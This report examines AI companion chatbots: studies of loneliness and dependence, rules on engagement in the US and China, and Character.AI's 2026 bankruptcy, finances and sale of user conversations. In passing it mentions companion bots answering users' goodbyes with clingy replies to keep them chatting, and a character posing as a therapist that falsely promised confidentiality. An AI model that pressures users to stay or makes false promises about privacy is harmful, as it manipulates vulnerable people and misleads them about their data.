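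A survey of people who do use companions also leaves cause and effect unclear. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analyzed more than 400,000 messages donated by 244 of them. Users with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship on the platform. Those who sought companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used the platform intensively and disclosed a lot about themselves. The companionship may have made them unhappy, or they may have sought it because they were already unhappy.

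In a randomized experiment by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots increased attachment but did not improve emotional or social health. This is better causal evidence and supports the worry about dependence more directly than the MIT and OpenAI trial does, but it does not show that the chatbots made people's lives worse.

In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but most companion users had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had at least one, so even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one.

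Kentucky cites a much higher figure from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. Differences in country, age and question wording probably explain more of the gap than any change in behavior. Neither survey can show how companions affected their users.

The experiments described here enrolled adults, while the lawsuits mostly concern children. Researchers could use Character.AI's age limit to learn more about teenagers. Users aged 17 and a half should have been much like users aged 18 and a half, except that the younger ones were supposed to lose open-ended chat for about six months. A study could compare the two groups' sleep, mood and friendships before and after the change. False birth dates would make any difference harder to detect, and the company would have to help find participants, but the study would measure the effect of taking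 away a product that teenagers had chosen to use, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Which rules touch engagement

Most of the new rules deal with what a chatbot says in a crisis, or whether users know they are talking to a machine. Only a few deal with how long or how often people use chatbots.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
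| FTC orders, September 2025 | Seven companies | Answers about making money from engagement and testing for harm | Product design |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | A suicide-prevention protocol and AI disclosure; for minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Training on engagement, sales prompts, adults' time |
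| New York's law, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions, for users of all ages | A protocol for suicidal users; reminders at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human | Training on engagement, sales prompts, total time |
| China's draft rules, December 2025 | Human-like chat services offered to the public in China | Break reminders after two hours, an easy exit, no design goal of causing addiction | Subscription prices and most advertising |
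| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from October 2025 | Companion chatbots | Age verification and a ban on companions for minors | Adults' engagement |
| AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025 | AI developers | Liability for defective AI systems | Specific design features |

The FTC asked the most direct questions. It requested detailed usage figures and asked how each company makes money from engagement, how it develops and approves characters, and how it checks for harm before and after release. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so its orders require companies to answer but not to change anything.

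An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Lawmakers removed this provision before passing the bill. Unpredictable rewards are a familiar feature of gambling, and restricting them might have affected features like Linky's random card draws, depending on whether a court attributed the reward to the chatbot or the surrounding app. The restriction on encouraging more use was much too vague, since even a good joke or a useful answer encourages people to keep talking.

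The provisions that survived are modest. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* highlights the requirements for a suicide-prevention protocol and for limits on sexually explicit content shown to minors. The only provision that directly concerns time is a break reminder after three hours, so a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night will never see it. New York's reminders come at the same interval, but they also appear at the start of a conversation and cover adults.

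California's enforcement provision may matter more than the reminder. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A Character.AI subscriber pays less than $1,000 in eight years, so even a few successful claims could exceed what a company earns from neglecting its duties. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

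On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm or put engagement ahead of safety. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors' use of the products. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chat for minors.

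China tightened its rules in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with engagement more directly than either American law. It told providers not to make addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required them to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would rule out many of the clingy replies in De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells. An exit rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can test a chatbot by saying goodbye and reading its reply. Proving that a company intended to cause addiction is much harder without its internal documents, and a company can train for retention while sincerely describing its goal as user satisfaction.

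Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro has proposed requiring chatbot companies to verify users' ages, obtain parental consent, periodically remind users that the chatbot is not human, and respond when children mention self-harm. His administration also wants to prohibit sexual or violent content featuring children. None of these proposals would restrict how a company trains a chatbot to keep adults using it.

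Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to hook children. The following month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which as written would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Companies would lose their youngest customers but would still have the same reasons to maximize engagement among adults.

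The AI LEAD Act would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government. It would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product, but courts would still have to decide the First Amendment question. It could also cover adults and any design feature that a plaintiff could prove was defective and harmful. If a company trains its chatbot to retain users, the missing evidence about long-term harm would then be much more valuable to both its lawyers and its users.

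## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the companies that earn more per user, 2025 to 2026

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets under court supervision. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. The next day its new chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of what the company had earned and spent.

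Rijo reported on the declaration in detail, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays further figures that 404 Media took from it. Adams came from Areté Partners, Character.AI's proposed financial adviser. He wanted the judge to approve a quick sale, though he had no long record at the company to defend.

### Revenue and costs

| Per month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
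|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing (average) | $13.8 million | $10 million | $7 million |
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January) | About $2 million (July) | $2.8 million (August) |
| Advertising | – | $0.5 million (July) | $2.5 million (August) |

The last computing figure is a monthly average of the $56.1 million the company spent from January to August 2026. The subscription figure for July 2025 is an estimate. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put revenue at an annual rate of about $30 million, or $2.5 million a month, and according to the declaration, $0.5 million of that month's revenue came from advertising.

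In August 2026, total revenue reached a record $5.3 million. The company still lost $8 million to $9 million, so it must have spent between $13.3 million and $14.3 million. From January through August, salaries and benefits averaged $2.5 million a month. If August was typical, another $4 million to $5 million went to everything else, including marketing and lawyers.

The company spent about $1.32 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs, which would make the August computing bill slightly smaller, at $6.0 million to $6.4 million, but still larger than revenue. Some of this computing was probably used to adapt models rather than generate replies. If adapting models took a quarter of the total, revenue would just have covered the cost of the conversations, with nothing left for staff.

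### One user's month

The table divides these figures by monthly users to show how little each user brought in. For mid-2025, it uses the 20 million users PYMNTS reported for February 2025, and for August 2026, the 12 million in the declaration.

| Per user per month | Mid-2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing | $0.50 | $0.58 |
| Subscriptions | $0.10 | $0.23 |
| Advertising | $0.03 | $0.21 |
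| Total revenue | $0.13 | $0.44 |

The calculation spreads each year's average computing bill evenly over the months and assumes that both user counts follow the same definition. If Character.AI still had 20 million users in August 2026, each would have cost $0.35 and brought in $0.27, but the ratio of cost to revenue would be the same.

The number of users seems to have fallen faster than the computing bill, so the cost per user rose. The people who left may have used the platform less than those who stayed. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Anand, the previous chief executive, put average use at 75 minutes a day when the platform had over 20 million users. By the time of the bankruptcy, the average was 120 minutes. But Rijo points out that Adams did not say whether his figures date from before or after the company ended open-ended chat for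 minors.

Few Character.AI users stayed for long. The company told the court that it had about 163 million current and past users, so only about one in 14 was still active in a given month. Some of the inactive users were children who had lost access, and some people may have had several accounts. Even so, Character.AI had very long sessions and high churn, like the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues described.

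At $9.99 a month, monthly subscription revenue of $2.8 million corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of 12 million users (1.4% if there were 20 million). This assumes that everyone paid the full monthly price and that the company counted revenue before app-store commissions. If it counted revenue after a 30% commission on every subscription, there would be about 400,000 subscribers, or 3.3% of 12 million users. Both results fit the estimate that fewer than 5% of users subscribe across the category.

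To cover August's costs from subscriptions and existing ads, Character.AI would have needed either 1.1 million to 1.2 million subscribers, about four times as many as it had, or about $40 a month from each of its 280,000 subscribers.

### Was an extra hour worth having?

Under the profit equation introduced earlier, an extra hour of chat with a free user makes money only if it brings in more from advertising than it costs in computing. In August 2026, advertising covered about 36% of the average monthly computing bill. This percentage doesn't depend on how many hours people chatted, because more hours would lower both revenue and cost per hour.

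The computing bill also covers subscribers, who may use the platform much more than free users. Advertising could have paid for the free users' share only if the average subscriber used about 75 times as much computing as the average free user. In that case, each subscriber would have cost about $16 a month and paid about $10. If the whole bill was for conversations, the company must therefore have lost money on either the free users or the subscribers.

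A single reply cost very little. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, from the investment-research site Sacra, cites the company and its infrastructure partners as saying it handled more than a billion queries a day. If each query produced one reply, $7 million a month comes to about 0.02 cents per reply, or 1.4 cents for an hour with 60 replies. This is roughly twice the earlier estimate based on Shazeer's price for computing, which is reasonable because that estimate assumed chips always run at full speed.

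On the same assumptions, advertising brought in half a cent an hour. A single ad at the $25-per-thousand rate mentioned earlier earns 2.5 cents, so this was equivalent to showing the average user one such ad every five hours. Users were complaining about the number of ads, so Character.AI was probably getting far less than $25 per thousand, which would fit Deepsee.io's view of companion apps as risky for brands. Many of its users may also have lived in countries where ads sell for less.

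### The remedies

Yicai reports that Anand acknowledged Character.AI had not made revenue a priority before 2025. The company launched advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and in March 2026 it negotiated a new revenue-sharing deal with a large ad provider. Adams attributed the growth in subscriptions to marketing and other efforts.

To reduce costs, the company moved its models to cheaper chips, cut staff and adapted open-weight models instead of building its own. Sacra reports that an improvement in January 2026 doubled the number of replies the same hardware could produce and halved the cost per token.

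These measures substantially reduced the company's losses. Between mid-2025 and August 2026, revenue doubled and the monthly computing bill fell by 30%, shrinking the gap between them from about $7.5 million to $1.7 million a month. But many employees had quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", in Adams's words as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Many users also hated the ads and the new models, and had protested against them on Reddit.

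Character.AI stopped building its own foundation models, which Adams presented as a way to save money. This saved some money, but those models were not the company's main expense. Character.AI had no pre-training team in 2025 and still spent $10 million a month on computing, so most of that bill must have come from running and adapting models for its users. The company had given up the research behind its original goal, and the remaining chat business could not cover its costs.

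### Looking for a buyer

In August 2025 Character.AI hired an investment bank to look for a buyer or new investors. The bank approached about 28 possible partners and received one proposal, which the company considered unusable. Adam Dunayer, the banker who took over the search in September 2026, told the court that the consistent feedback was that people were impressed by the product and its users, but "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

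Dunayer had a reason to emphasize this explanation, because he was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, and a long, unsuccessful search supported his case. Potential buyers might also have found it more polite to mention the lawsuits than to criticize the business. But the lawsuits were a serious obstacle to buying the whole company, because the buyer could inherit them.

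A bankruptcy sale can avoid that. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell assets "free and clear" of many existing claims if the judge approves. The buyer gets the app, and people with claims against the old company seek payment from its remaining assets, including the proceeds of the sale.

Character.AI still had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), enough to cover about seven months of losses at the August rate. It owed more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Because it filed while it still had cash, the company could keep the platform running during an auction. It warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a workable offer to continue it.

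### Disney takes the staff

In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. A year later, Disney became the first bidder for the company's technology. It offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain of the company's legal claims. Disney had paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy.

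Of the 86 full-time employees Character.AI had at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney. By the time of the court filings, 18 remained on the payroll, including six who worked on safety, and the company expected only eight to stay through the case. Under an agreement signed in September, Disney would lend some of its new employees' time back to Character.AI to keep the platform running.

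Adams disclosed that Disney had hired the company's chief executive before the bankruptcy. He did not name the person, but Anand had held the job since June 2025. Anand had described Character.AI as a place for stories, fans and film studios, so moving to Disney was an obvious way to continue that plan.

This was Character.AI's second license-and-hire deal in just over two years. Google's 2024 payment worked out to roughly $84 million per researcher hired, and Disney's $20 million to about $300,000 per employee. Both payments covered more than hiring, but the difference suggests that the market valued researchers who could build a general model much more than a team that ran a character app.

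### Who gets the conversations?

Disney did not want the app, so Character.AI still had to sell the platform, including the brand, the models and the users' accounts and chats. In October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to any sale. They objected to the proposed auction rules, but Judge Brendan Shannon indicated at an October 30 hearing that he would overrule their objections, and he approved the rules on November 4.

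The next day the company published a standard contract for bidders. It included none of the nine conditions that the attorneys general had set for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Under the contract, statements or investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious change in the company's condition, so a buyer could not back out by citing them as one.

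On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the "stalking horse" for its platform, meaning a first bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum for the auction. The buyer offered $10 million in cash and would also take over some liabilities. In the contract, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order allowing user data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protecting the buyer from liability for earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

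One reasonable argument for transferring the chats is that a companion or character loses much of its value to a user without its history, as Replika's customers had shown. But people had typed these messages to a different company, sometimes after false assurances. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quotes this promise from the attorneys general's filing and argues that the judge should pause the sale until somebody establishes how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data. The attorneys general raised the same question on November 20.

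The company answered part of this objection by announcing that the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18, or data associated with them, and that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". This protects only the minors whom Character.AI has identified, and a teenager with a false birth date would still count as an adult. Withholding an account also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from its conversations. The models are part of the sale, so Jones's question about their training remains open even if the company removes every child's chats.

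### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction at the start of December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and "other valuable consideration", according to Character.AI's December 2 statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Immersive Holdings, a rival bidder, can buy the platform if the deal falls through. Disney won its license for the original $20 million.

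Competition had therefore raised the cash price to about two and a half times the original offer, but it was still less than five months of revenue at the August rate. With Disney's $20 million, the bids add up to a little over 5% of the $1 billion valuation investors gave the company in 2023. The News International reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts, which puts the cash price at about $1.18 per account.

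Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed only in November and belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors. Character.AI has promised that its new owner will maintain its safety and privacy standards, but the November contract did not require the buyer to keep them after the sale.

The sale was still pending in early December. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both deals around December 31 if the judge approved them.

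### What other companion apps earn

Character.AI went bankrupt in a growing market. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices from January to March 2026, over twelve times what they made in the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Appfigures had estimated that consumers spent $221 million on such apps in total up to July 2025. The two totals may cover different apps and kinds of revenue, but if they are roughly comparable, spending has accelerated sharply.

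Even at its August peak, Character.AI would have earned only about $16 million in a quarter, roughly a tenth of that market. The table compares four businesses' revenue with their reported user numbers.

| App | Revenue, annual rate | Users | Revenue per user per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replika | $24–30 million | About 2 million | $1.00–1.25 |
| Character.AI, August 2026 | $64 million | 12 million | $0.44 |
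| Chai | About $40 million | Over 10 million | Up to $0.33 |
| Talkie and Xingye, early 2025 | $25 million | 20 million | $0.10 |

The figures for Replika come from Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, and those for Chai come from Sacra's article on Character.AI. They are rougher than the figures in the other two rows, which come from court and stock-exchange documents. Sacra does not define "users" for either company. Replika's 2 million are presumably regular users, since the company profile cited earlier gave a total of 35 million. If Chai's 10 million includes people who have stopped using the app, its revenue per active user is higher than the table indicates.

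Replika earns two to three times as much per user as Character.AI did, probably because it asks for money earlier. It charges for voice calls, role-play and romantic relationships, while Character.AI gave away role-play, its main attraction, and charged mostly for convenience. Sacra notes that Replika's approach limits its audience to people willing to commit before the app has become a habit. The approach also produces a smaller business, with less than half of Character.AI's peak revenue.

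If Character.AI had earned as much per user as Replika, its 12 million users would have brought in $12 million to $15 million a month, close to its August costs. But it could hardly have kept 12 million users at Replika's prices. Many of them wanted to try dozens of characters for free, and free users made some of those characters.

Chai earned less per user than Character.AI did in August 2026, at least by this count, but more than Character.AI had in mid-2025. Sacra attributes Chai's revenue partly to smaller in-house models, which reduced computing costs. That would fit Chai's early finding that several small models could retain users better than GPT-3.5. But Chai has since adapted a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so its replies may now cost more to generate.

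None of this establishes that Chai or Replika makes a profit. Character.AI itself had record revenue two months before it went bankrupt.

### Does the case show that AI loses money?

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, called the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. In his view, Character.AI did what critics expected AI companies in general to do, spending enormous sums to run its product, earning little, and making the product worse in a failed attempt to save money. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he also argues that many other AI companies have similar costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have survived by raising more money, while Google and Meta can subsidize AI with their advertising businesses.

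Character.AI's efficiency supports this view. Its engineers were unusually good at lowering the cost of each reply, and it could start from open-weight models that other companies had paid to train. By 2025 it no longer paid to develop its own large models, an expense the leading AI companies still have. If a company with these advantages spends more on computing than it earns, a rival that also has to train its own models might do worse.

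An alternative explanation is that Character.AI was a badly priced business with unusual legal trouble, but the legal trouble cannot explain the losses. Even if the $4 million to $5 million in August costs that did not go on computing or staff had all been legal fees, the company would still have lost about $4 million that month without them, with no money for marketing or an office. Insurers had also reimbursed some of its settlements. Koebler reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

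Legal trouble helps explain why nobody financed the losses for longer. The gap between revenue and computing costs had narrowed by about $450,000 a month since mid-2025. If the company's losses had kept shrinking at that pace, it would have broken even after about 19 more months and lost about $80 million on the way. It had large debts and $59.4 million in cash. A startup with a popular product can often raise that much, but by Dunayer's account, the lawsuits and regulators had put off 28 possible partners. The improvement was also far from certain to continue, since much of it came from adding ads to an app whose users were already angry about them.

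Pricing is the stronger part of the alternative explanation. About 97% of Character.AI's users paid nothing, and the company had no advertising until mid-2025. A much smaller service, for subscribers only, might have come close to supporting itself. If subscribers used four times as much computing as free users, serving them would have cost about $600,000 a month and left $2.2 million of their payments, nearly enough for the average payroll in 2026. But subscribers eventually leave, and without free users the company would have needed another way to replace them. Kindroid is now trying a version of this approach, offering a short preview instead of a free tier.

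The accounts are therefore good evidence against the kind of AI business in which millions of people chat for hours without paying and ads bring in half a cent an hour. They are much weaker evidence about companies whose customers use AI for work. An hour of role-play and an hour of programming may need similar amounts of computing, but an employer may pay many times more for the programming. MiniMax's high margin on business customers in 2025 showed that difference, although the margin may not have lasted.

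If the judge approves the sale, Smirks and Pangs will get an adult user base, a well-known brand and working models, without the old company's debts or, under the terms it sought, liability for past conversations. It could raise prices or restrict free use without having to justify a billion-dollar valuation. If the platform still can't cover its computing bill, the lawsuits will no longer explain the shortfall.
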